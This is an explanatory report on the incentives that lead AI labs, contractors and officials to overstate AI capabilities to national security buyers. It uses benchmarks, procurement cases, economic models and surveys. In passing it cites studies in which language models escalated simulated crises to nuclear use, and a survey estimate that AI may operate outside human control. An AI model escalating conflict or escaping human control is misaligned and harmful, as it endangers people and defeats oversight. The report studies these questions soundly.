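# Incentives for overstating AI capabilities to national security decision makers

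## What counts as overstating an AI capability to a government?

An overstatement is a claim that an AI system can do more, is more reliable, or will gain a capability sooner than the evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes it. Governments buy AI systems, deploy them, restrict their export and plan for rivals who have them, but few of the officials who make these decisions can test a system themselves. They rely on others' descriptions, such as those from the company that built the model, the contractor that wants to install it, or a colleague whose programme depends on it.

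Overstating AI capabilities to governments is a problem older than current AI technology. In 1983 the US military's research arm began a ten-year, $1 billion programme in machine intelligence, which computer scientists criticised from the start as unrealistic. According to *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), the Pentagon considered the programme such a failure that funders shied away from the field and abandoned promising research.

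Whether a claim is an overstatement depends on the evidence for it when the speaker makes it, not on how large the claim is. AI has often advanced faster than sceptics expected, and some claims that sounded absurd turned out to be correct.

### Capability, reliability and operational effectiveness

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Reliability is how often it does the task correctly under the conditions in which people will use it. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software tools) completes a task in 70% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A vendor could truthfully report either number. The 99.8% describes capability, but an officer who runs the agent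 once each morning has only a 17% chance of going five mornings without a failure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems), one with 165 general-assistant tasks and the other with 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected faults into the agents' tools. Accuracy rose substantially across the period, while overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many had trouble when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Newer models were better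 at judging their chances of success, and they broke fewer rules. Neither benchmark is military, and the researchers tried only one software set-up on each, so the size of the gap in an intelligence or targeting task is unknown. Still, a rising accuracy score is weak evidence that a system has become dependable.

A further step is operational effectiveness, which is whether a system helps real users achieve a mission against a real opponent. In its instruction on operational testing, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in contested, congested and constrained environments. Because the definition applies to the unit, a translation model can be accurate and reliable but still ineffective if soldiers can't use it when the enemy jams their data link. The instruction covers reliability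 separately, under operational suitability, along with maintenance, training, safety and logistics.

A claim about an AI system's capability can be overstated even if the system meets its contract's specifications. The *Mission Focused Evaluation Guidance* from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) treats written requirements as an aid to evaluation. Under that guidance, the ultimate purpose of testing is to find out whether representative operators can accomplish the mission with the system in its intended environment.

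### From benchmark to demonstration to field

If a language model correctly answers 90% of the questions in a benchmark about intelligence reports, the result shows only that it answered 90% of those questions. Even if nobody invents anything, a brochure may then say that the model "understands intelligence reports", and a commander may later hear that it "can do an analyst's job".

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a civilian equivalent, in which people conclude that a model has a doctor's expertise because it scores well on multiple-choice medical exams, although these cover only a small part of what doctors do. The researchers reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so some reported leads could be due to chance. About half of the benchmarks were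 meant to measure abstract qualities such as "reasoning" but didn't define them clearly. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Such faults can also make a model look worse than it is, for instance when a correct answer loses marks for its formatting.

A demonstration of a working system is real evidence of capability, but the presenter usually picks the task, the data, the operator and the day. *AI & Military Procurement* (Verbruggen, 2020) describes two ways this can create an illusion. Some companies sold products as autonomous while people operated them behind the scenes, a practice nicknamed "fauxtomation". Others simplified the surroundings until the machine could handle them, as when advocates of self-driving cars proposed separate roads without ordinary cars,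 cyclists or pedestrians.

Testing for field use takes many of these choices away from the seller. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults. According to a National Academies study of AI in the US Air Force, operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. DoD's instruction requires trained operators, a system representative of the production version, and realistic threats. Contractor staff may take part only to the extent that they would support the system in real operations. A separate event called an operational demonstration can support an initial production decision in some faster programmes, but it sometimes yields only a preliminary evaluation. An official who hears that a system "passed its operational demonstration" should ask which kind of evaluation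 it was.

For models sold by frontier labs (the companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), this last stage is the least developed. DoD (2024), in a companion manual on testing AI-enabled systems, tells testers to hold back a dataset that the developers never see, but the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release. With so little time, a commander may have to rely mostly on benchmark scores and demonstrations.

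### A true figure that misleads

A company offers a system that finds missile launchers in satellite images. It correctly classifies 95% of launchers and 95% of other objects. Both figures are true. The system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All objects | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

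The system raises 590 alarms, and 95 of them (about 16%) correctly point at a launcher.

DoD's manual on testing AI distinguishes accuracy, recall and precision. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%. Recall is the share of actual launchers that the system finds, here 95 out of 100. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16%. The company's "95%" is honest as a statement of accuracy or recall, but a listener could take it to mean that each alarm is 95% likely to be a launcher, which is a claim about precision that the company did not make.

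Precision is low because launchers are rare. If *p* is the share of objects that are launchers, precision for this detector is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). Precision is 95% when half the images in a test set show launchers, so a company that used such a set could report 95% for all three measures. The same detector's precision is 16% when one object in a hundred is a launcher, and slightly under 2% when one in a thousand is. For even half of the alarms to be correct at one in a hundred, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. Accuracy alone is not a useful measure here, because at that same share of launchers a device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

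The detector could still save a team of image analysts a great deal of work, since it reduces 10,000 objects to 590 and misses only five launchers. Using it to trigger a strike would be disastrous. Whether "95%" overstates the system depends on how the buyer plans to use it, and on whether the error rates hold up once an opponent starts using camouflage and decoys.

### Four kinds of overstatement

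The most familiar kind of overstatement is about the speaker's own system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) describes companies that marketed language models as able to replace human analysts immediately in sensitive intelligence work. According to the article, these claims did not sufficiently account for invented answers, the shortage of clean and secure military data, and the difficulty of verifying a model's output.

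People can also overstate the danger a system poses. A developer may have reasons to do so, since a dangerous model is also a powerful one. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported one specialist's charge that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI, including its Claude Mythos model, were pure hype. Critics of AI can also overstate its danger, even when they have nothing to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that studies in which language models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear use, tested them in unrealistic conditions. In the article's own experiments, telling a model to be cautious significantly reduced escalation. This is a fair objection to the more alarming readings of those studies, although the reduced rate of escalation may still be unsafe.

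A third target is the strength of a rival country. These claims often describe a capability gap, one country's supposed lead over another in a weapon or technology. Threat inflation means presenting a rival or a danger as greater than the evidence supports. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an academic critique of this framing, examined what AI companies told the US government when it asked for comments on its 2025 AI plan. It found that the major companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security, and argued that such language turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. A filing can have this effect without any false statement about China, so the language alone does not prove threat inflation.

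Finally, speakers can overstate the speed of progress. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) contends that talk of a race towards human-level AI justified aggressive investment and made developers look like strategic assets, despite doubts about whether and when such AI was feasible. Some of that scepticism now looks mistaken. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by late 2026 at least three frontier labs had told the US government that progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption was much faster than expected. An official who had dismissed every claim of rapid progress as salesmanship would have been badly prepared. If a forecast names a date and a specific task, officials can at least check later whether it was right.

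One briefing can combine all four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: "Our model is ready, it is too dangerous to fall into the wrong hands, China is close behind, and the next version arrives in six months."

### Lies, selective truth and sincere optimism

A company that sells a product as "autonomous" while hiding its human operators is lying. Scholars use the term strategic misrepresentation for deliberate distortion meant to win approval or money for a project. Selective reporting is harder to object to because each statement is true. For example, the seller of the launcher detector might quote its accuracy but leave out its precision, or the developer of an agent might report only the best of five runs.

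Some optimism about AI is sincere. In interviews for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), several people at commercial AI firms saw a gap in the Pentagon's knowledge of AI. They believed they would serve the country by showing the department what AI can do and being candid about what it cannot. Buyers have hopes too. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that US planners pursued AI and autonomy in the hope of observing, deciding and acting much faster than any opponent.

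Lies, honest mistakes and selective truths are difficult to tell apart from outside, because a wrong forecast looks the same whether or not the forecaster believed it. They also call for different responses. Penalties may deter a liar but will have little effect on an engineer who honestly expects the next version to work. A test under realistic conditions is more useful in the engineer's case. When a claim is selectively true, the buyer needs the missing figures.

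### Speakers, listeners and channels

Claims to governments about AI capabilities come mainly from frontier labs, defence contractors, outside advisers, and officials who need money for their programmes. The audience includes programme managers, who run individual purchases, as well as military commanders, intelligence chiefs, legislators and ministers. How a claim is delivered affects how much of it the audience can check.

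| Channel | Typical speakers | Typical listeners | What a listener can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Labs, contractors, intelligence officials | Intelligence chiefs, commanders, ministers | Little, without in-house experts who have access |
| Hearing | Executives, academics, officials seeking budgets | Legislators | The words are on record, but the data often are not |
| Proposal or written submission | Contractors, labs, advisers | Programme managers, policy staff | Written promises, against later results |
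| Demonstration | Contractors, labs, programme offices | Commanders, programme managers | One performance in chosen conditions |
| Published model report | Labs | Anyone | Whatever methods and scores the lab discloses |

Someone who hears claims about an AI system may later repeat them to others. A programme manager who listens to a contractor in spring may defend the same system before a budget committee in autumn, often with the contractor's figures. Roles were similarly mixed in the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry's visions of the future were used there in place of evidence, but the examples it quotes also come from outside industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of curing cancer, Senator Richard Blumenthal of help against climate change, and the academic Stuart Russell of a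 cash value of at least $14 quadrillion.

Private talks leave less of a record. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while the companies pitched ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

The cryptography findings of late 2026 also reached the government in private, and public descriptions of them differed. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the two companies said these were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, spoke of a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms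 pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The NSA also said, in a statement with two other agencies, that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). VandeHei wrote that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

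These statements can all be true, since a threat may be significant without being immediate, and none is clearly an overstatement. But a minister who heard only one of them could judge the threat very differently from a minister who heard another. The labs are withholding their methods for security reasons, so outside cryptographers cannot tell which description is most accurate. The NSA has specialists who can judge such findings, but most legislators rely on someone else's summary.

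## Why do labs and contractors gain from overstating?

A company that sells an AI system has usually run it many thousands of times and knows where it tends to fail, while the official who may buy it has seen a briefing and perhaps a demonstration. The company can make an ambitious claim with almost no effort, but the official would need trained users, realistic data and months of work to check it. If the claim wins the contract, the company soon starts getting paid. Failure may take years to appear, and by then the managers on both sides have often moved to other jobs.

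In 2018 the US Army began developing headsets that combine AI with augmented reality, and it later awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to supply them. The partnership never produced an effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Toh and Ayoub also question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor AI systems, because many of them are proprietary. A buyer without that data has to ask the seller how well the product is working.

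A lab knows its model better than a buyer does, but it may know very little about a classified mission, so some of its claims about military use are guesses.

### Why a seller's word loses value

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that carry no direct penalty or expense for the sender and that the listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender divides the possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the messages can convey.

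Suppose a system's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to fund it at a level equal to its quality, the seller wants 10 points more than that, and each dislikes overfunding as much as underfunding by the same amount. A seller whose system has a quality of 62 can't credibly report "62", because if the buyer believed exact numbers, the seller would report "72". The seller can credibly send only two messages, "weak" for systems below 30 and "strong" for systems above 30. A buyer who hears "weak" funds the system at 15, the middle of that range, and a buyer who hears "strong" funds it at 65. A seller whose system has a quality of exactly 30 wants funding of 40, which is 25 points from either level, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

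| Extra funding the seller wants | The most that its messages can reveal |
|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact quality |
| 5 points | One of three bands: 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 |
| 10 points | One of two bands: 0–30 or 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

The bands are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, so the buyer learns more from an admission of weakness than from a claim of strength. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if its interests match the receiver's, but nothing of value if they are directly opposed.

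In this model, the buyer knows the seller's motive and discounts the claim accordingly, so the loss falls partly on sellers of good systems, who cannot convince the buyer that their claims are true. The model can explain why a government overpays only if the buyer underestimates the seller's bias or passes the claim to someone who does.

Many real claims are also partly checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to communication in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A score on a public benchmark that anyone can rerun is near the second end, while a promise about what next year's model will do on a classified network is close to pure cheap talk.

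### Forecasts that win approval

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, describes how sellers and sponsors use unverifiable forecasts to win funding. His paper *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) sums up strategic misrepresentation as "Underestimated costs + Overestimated benefits = Funding". It quotes a consultant who once asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that if they gave the true expected costs, "nothing would be built".

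The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, writing with Dan Lovallo in 2003, blamed overruns and disappointing results mainly on sincere optimism. Flyvbjerg objected that when an organisation presses its forecasters for a favourable forecast and they supply it, deception is the more accurate word. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg later agreed that both causes operate, and that their relative importance depends on how much pressure forecasters face. Optimism probably explains any bias on a small project that no senior leader is watching, while deliberate distortion probably matters more on a large one that a minister must have. By that reasoning, an official should be more suspicious of the forecast for a flagship AI programme than of one for a small trial.

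The case for deception relies partly on how long the errors have lasted. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) argues that honest optimists would learn from their mistakes and make more accurate forecasts over time, but the forecasts in its data on infrastructure projects did not become more accurate. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that experts learn so reliably from their own or other people's mistakes. The case also draws on some direct testimony from forecasters and managers who were persuaded to talk about misrepresentation in two studies, one British and one American.

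Most of this evidence comes from roads, railways and buildings, and it applies to military AI only by analogy. Researchers found the pattern because a railway's final cost and passenger numbers usually become public, but a classified AI programme may leave no such public record. However, AI models have sometimes exceeded forecasts of their capabilities, so an optimistic forecast about AI is less suspect in itself than one about a railway.

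### Why programme managers can't afford candour

A contractor's claims usually reach senior leaders through a government programme manager, who also has reasons to be positive. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin writes that the manager's main concern is the programme's survival. A programme that loses its funding early can never prove its worth, and a manager who reports every fault helps other programmes competing for the same money. Lin therefore expects managers to give at least cautiously optimistic reports, whatever they privately think.

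The manager may also believe the report. Lin describes motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence. A manager who thinks this way accepts a good demonstration at once and finds a reason to discount each bad test. Outsiders can't tell this manager from one who knowingly overstates results, and the effect on the budget may be the same. Lin describes the incentives but does not measure how often managers give in to them.

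At a defence conference in September 2026, an official told a reporter that the Pentagon should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". With a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude, the official could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's own AI portal did not yet let users build agents or connect the model to their email. The official asked for anonymity to speak candidly (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Officials ask for anonymity for many reasons, but this one had little to gain by making the remark under their own name.

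Newer defence companies have different incentives from older ones. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's costs plus a profit, which critics say rewards delay. Lin's "defense-technology entrepreneurs" spend private capital first and then offer a product they describe as ready for use. Having more of their own money at risk gives them a reason to build something that works, but once they have spent their investors' money, they also badly need a sale. Lin notes that these companies' confidence comes from their business model and design philosophy, and that they have no established track record.

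Sellers can also defend a claim about software more easily after a bad result, because the limits on software are much less tangible than the physical and manufacturing limits on a gun or an aircraft. A seller whose AI system fails a test can say that the next update will fix the problem. This excuse is hard to reject because models do improve quickly, and sometimes the update does fix the problem.

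### Honest bids can still mislead

Overstatement can occur even when sellers are neither dishonest nor optimistic. Suppose five companies bid to supply a system, and all five systems would score 70 on the task. Each company estimates its own score honestly, with a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 60 and 80. Each company's estimate is correct on average, but the buyer picks the highest of the five, which averages 81.6. The buyer expects about 82, gets 70, and may well conclude that the winner lied.

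Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*), so a standard error of 10 adds 11.6 points to the winning estimate. The winning estimate averages 75.6 with two bidders and 85.4 with ten. More competition therefore makes the winning bid more misleading if the buyer takes it at face value.

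This happens even when the systems are not equally good. Call the buyer's choice A and the truly best system B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true score is no higher than B's. So A's estimate exceeds its true score by at least as much as B's does, and B's excess averages zero. The effect shrinks when the systems differ widely, because the buyer then usually picks the best one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for three alternatives. On the scale used here, the average disappointment is 8.5 points if all three are equal and 2.2 points if their true scores are 60, 70 and 80.

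It also shrinks when the bidders' errors move together. If all five companies used the same faulty benchmark, which added 8 points to every score, the fault would not affect who won. The buyer would still overestimate the winner by 8 points, but because of the benchmark rather than because it chose the highest scorer.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each claim with what the buyer already knew. Suppose the true scores of similar systems vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 10. If a claimed score of 82 has a standard error of 10, the buyer should give the claim and the prior average equal weight and estimate the true score at 76. Ben-Haim asks where the buyer would get such prior figures. They may not exist for a new type of AI system.

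The same example shows how honest error can turn into deliberate inflation. With five honest bidders, each has a 20% chance of winning. If one adds 10 points to its estimate while the others stay honest, its chance rises to about 49%. If it cautiously subtracts 10 points, its chance falls to about 5%. If all five add 10 points, each again has a 20% chance, but the winning bid now averages 91.6. A company that dislikes exaggeration may still exaggerate because it fears losing bids if it is the only one to refrain.

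Selection also weakens the argument that persistent errors must come from deception. Buyers who keep choosing the most attractive forecast will keep being disappointed, even if every forecaster is honest and learns from experience. A gap between a contractor's claim and the system's later performance is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the contractor lied.

### How much money is at stake

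In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total (CDAO, 2025). But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of its award, about 1% of the company's ceiling.

For companies of this size, the position they gain from such a contract can be worth more than the first payment. The awards paid for prototypes in areas from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) shows what the companies had agreed to build, using more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a lawsuit. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the military now runs on its classified networks. A company bidding for a prototype therefore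 has a reason to promise a great deal, although this does not show that any of the four did.

The largest figures involve Palantir, a data-analysis company. Its agreement with the Army, also from July 2025, merged 75 existing contracts and allows purchases of up to $10 billion over as many as ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) stressed that this was a maximum and that the agreement did not commit it to any particular spending. EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir's Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025) reports that the Army received one bid. Wakeman's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave Palantir up to $244 million more in work without competition in August 2026. A memo ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software. Agencies that start with a product and look for a need may skip a test that buyers normally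 apply to a seller's claims, which is whether the product meets a need they have already stated.

Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems and for surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. That total is a rough guide to how much labs and contractors could earn, because it draws on contract ceilings, including the one for the Army's headsets, and counts the cost of aircraft and drones as well as the AI inside them. A firmer example is the Maven Smart System, which gathers military data and helps commanders choose targets. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024.

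A claim about what a company's AI can do may raise the company's valuation by more than the value of the contract it wins. If investors value a company at 20 times its annual revenue, a claim that persuades them to expect another $50 million a year adds $1 billion to the company's value, before the government has paid for anything. Having a military customer can also reassure banks, hospitals and allied governments that a product is secure and serious. The company's founders and employees often own shares, so they gain even if the military system later disappoints.

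### Why a lab may gain from stressing danger

Critics of the labs say that warning about a model's dangers can bring a lab prestige, access and favourable rules. A warning that a model could disable a power grid also advertises the model's capabilities to customers, investors and potential employees. Officials who take the warning seriously need advice, and the people best able to give it work for the lab. Its executives get meetings with ministers and intelligence chiefs, and a chance to shape the government's response. Concern about risk can even count as a qualification for government work. When CDAO announced the 2025 awards, it described frontier AI companies as leaders in building advanced models and as pioneers in addressing their "potential benefits and risks".

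The third benefit is that regulation can weaken a large lab's smaller competitors. Suppose a new safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but 20% for a rival with $100 million. The large lab could publicly support the rule, accept the cost, and face fewer competitors. This advantage disappears or reverses if the rule exempts small companies or if its costs grow with a company's size.

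Contractors can also gain from warnings about a rival country's strength. Toh and Ayoub quote Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China. Sankar blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy. A government that agrees with him will probably buy more software, faster. Toh and Ayoub also find that industry leaders are becoming more involved in policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees the technologies they sell.

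The labs reply that they have a duty to warn. They see a new capability first, often months before outsiders, and a government that learns of it late cannot prepare. A lab's warning may well be true even if the lab profits from the fear it creates. If every warning from an interested party were dismissed as marketing, a lab that found a real danger would have no acceptable way to report it.

Speaking about danger can also lose a company business. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring certain uses of its models connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and began moving its classified work to other suppliers. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).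 A company that cared only about sales would probably have given way. The case is imperfect evidence because the dispute was about how the military could use the models, not how capable they were, and because a reputation for principle may attract other customers.

A lab's motive to overstate does little to show whether its warning is true. The logic of cheap talk suggests giving more weight to a warning when the lab loses something by making it, or when the warning names a specific task that someone else can test. A lab can say that a model is too powerful to release, without giving details, as easily as it can write a sales slogan.

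### What restrains sellers

A contractor that hopes to sell to the same customer for decades has a reason to be accurate, but that reason is weaker if a failure will take longer to come to light. If an inflated claim brings a company $50 million in profit now, its discovery might cost the company $20 million a year in lost business from then on. At a discount rate of 15%, which is plausible for a risky business, those losses are worth $133 million today if they begin in a year, so overstating would lose money. If they begin in ten years, they are worth only $38 million, and overstating is profitable. An executive who plans to leave in three years may ignore those later losses.

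Rivals can expose a weak product much sooner. In August 2026, the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Someone who doubts one model's answer can now give the same task to another. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month. Vincent reported that Michael also said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found Grok far faster than both. Michael was relaying users' opinions without test results, and his department was fighting Anthropic in court, but his account does show that users compare these systems.

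Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had already moved away from Anthropic, so a lab can lose most of its classified business within months. But that work moved because of a dispute over contract terms, and it is less clear that the Pentagon would act as fast over an exaggerated claim. Competition also varies by product. Chatbots are easy to replace, but a platform that holds an army's data and connects dozens of its systems is not, and the Army's largest such agreement drew a single bid.

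Rivals also have no wish to challenge some of each other's claims. A lab gains by showing that a competitor's model is worse than advertised, but not by disputing the idea that AI will transform warfare, because that belief enlarges the market for all of them. Competition therefore does more to correct claims about particular products than claims about the technology as a whole.

Concern for reputation discourages overstatement most when many people can test a lab's claims. When a lab releases a model to the public, customers and independent researchers start testing it the same day, and a false claim would hurt the lab's civilian business, which is much larger than its military business. Legal penalties for false statements also discourage overstatement. A version tuned for the military and running on a classified network has far fewer users, and those who find its faults may not be free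 to describe them.

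## Why do officials accept and repeat inflated claims?

Officials who know that sellers gain from exaggerating should discount what sellers say. But they need some independent idea of how good the system is to know how much to discount, and many have none. Others could check the claim but have reasons not to. They may have promised to adopt AI quickly, or trust advisers who have invested in the industry.

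### What practitioners say about their own community

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people with experience of US national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The think tank sent 350 invitations, first through professional networks and then to people whom participants suggested. Respondents completed the survey between late April and mid-July 2026, 16 of them in an interview, and could claim $150 for doing so. About 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of that group had served in the Department of Defense.

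The respondents expected a great deal of AI. Their median best guess was that systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field would emerge in 2032. When asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 78% chose cybersecurity and defence, and 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning. They were also worried, with 72% placing adversaries' misuse of AI among the top three threats and 59% naming slow response as one of the main gaps in the country's defences against AI threats.

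Asked in an open question to name the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, many respondents cited a lack of expertise inside government, and several connected it with dependence on industry. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation", and another thought policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". A third said that AI companies keep promising that everything is possible, although their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Others thought the community underestimated AI, and one wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". At least one respondent thought leaders overestimated what AI can do soon and underestimated how hard it is to fit into military equipment.

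These answers are opinions, and the question invited criticism, since anyone asked to name a gap will probably name one. The report does not give the number of respondents who raised dependence on industry. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that their recruiting may have favoured people who already see AI as an important policy issue. Cybersecurity Dive nevertheless listed among the key findings that the government cannot verify frontier labs' claims. The respondents believe this, and many are well placed to know, but a survey of beliefs can't establish it. To learn how often officials are misled, researchers would have to compare what sellers told officials with how the systems later performed, and this survey did not include that comparison.

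Officials who depend on a company don't necessarily believe it. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a crisis exercise that brought leaders of AI labs together with former senior officials. The industry participants kept looking to the officials to use the AI tools decisively, but the officials replied that industry had the experts and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy.

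### How senators handled unproven claims

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages by theme. Three beliefs recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies that build it serve the nation's values and interests.

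Leach argues that senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats and spoke as if the claims had been proven. For example, at the first hearing, Sam Altman said he hoped OpenAI's tools would one day help with cancer and climate change, but cautioned that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

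The study is less convincing about where senators got their ideas. It presents the belief that AI is unstoppable as one senators took from industry. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also selects examples and does not count how many unproven claims witnesses made or how many of them a senator questioned. The study therefore shows that some claims went unchallenged, but not that most did.

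Leach is openly critical of the industry, and this affects how the study interprets the testimony. The study describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly representative of the technology industry, but its list labels only eight of the 21 simply as "tech industry". Counting everyone with a past or present tie to the industry raises the number to 13, but that includes Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who had signed a public call to pause the training of the most powerful models. Leach also holds that AI models copy and never learn, and that the technology will never live up to its promoters' claims. The last claim is a forecast, which the study does not test. A reader who thought an AI-assisted cancer cure plausible would class fewer of the statements as hype. The change from Altman's words to Blumenthal's is in the transcripts, whatever the reader's opinion. None of the six hearings was about buying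 military systems, so committees that oversee the armed forces may question witnesses differently.

People can drop caveats even when they aren't selling AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the practitioner survey, changed the meaning of at least three results.

| Result in the full survey report | Version in the press release |
|---|---|
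| The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years | "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years" |
| Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the most they would accept | 61% held this view, with no mention that the figure covers only about half the sample |
| 87% thought AI could infer sensitive information from open sources | "Near unanimity" that current models can infer classified information |

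The first version is wrong, because a median estimate of 33% means that half the respondents put the chance at 33% or higher. The second omits how few people the figure describes, since 61% of 56 is 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. All three changes make the result sound more alarming or more certain. Anyone can correct them by checking the full report, which is free.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

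A legislator who hears a summary of a classified test has no report to check it against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that senior NSA officials had argued for keeping Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's ban on the company. They said that without Mythos, the agency would have far more difficulty finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials also said tests were under way to see whether the model could help break into highly protected foreign networks.

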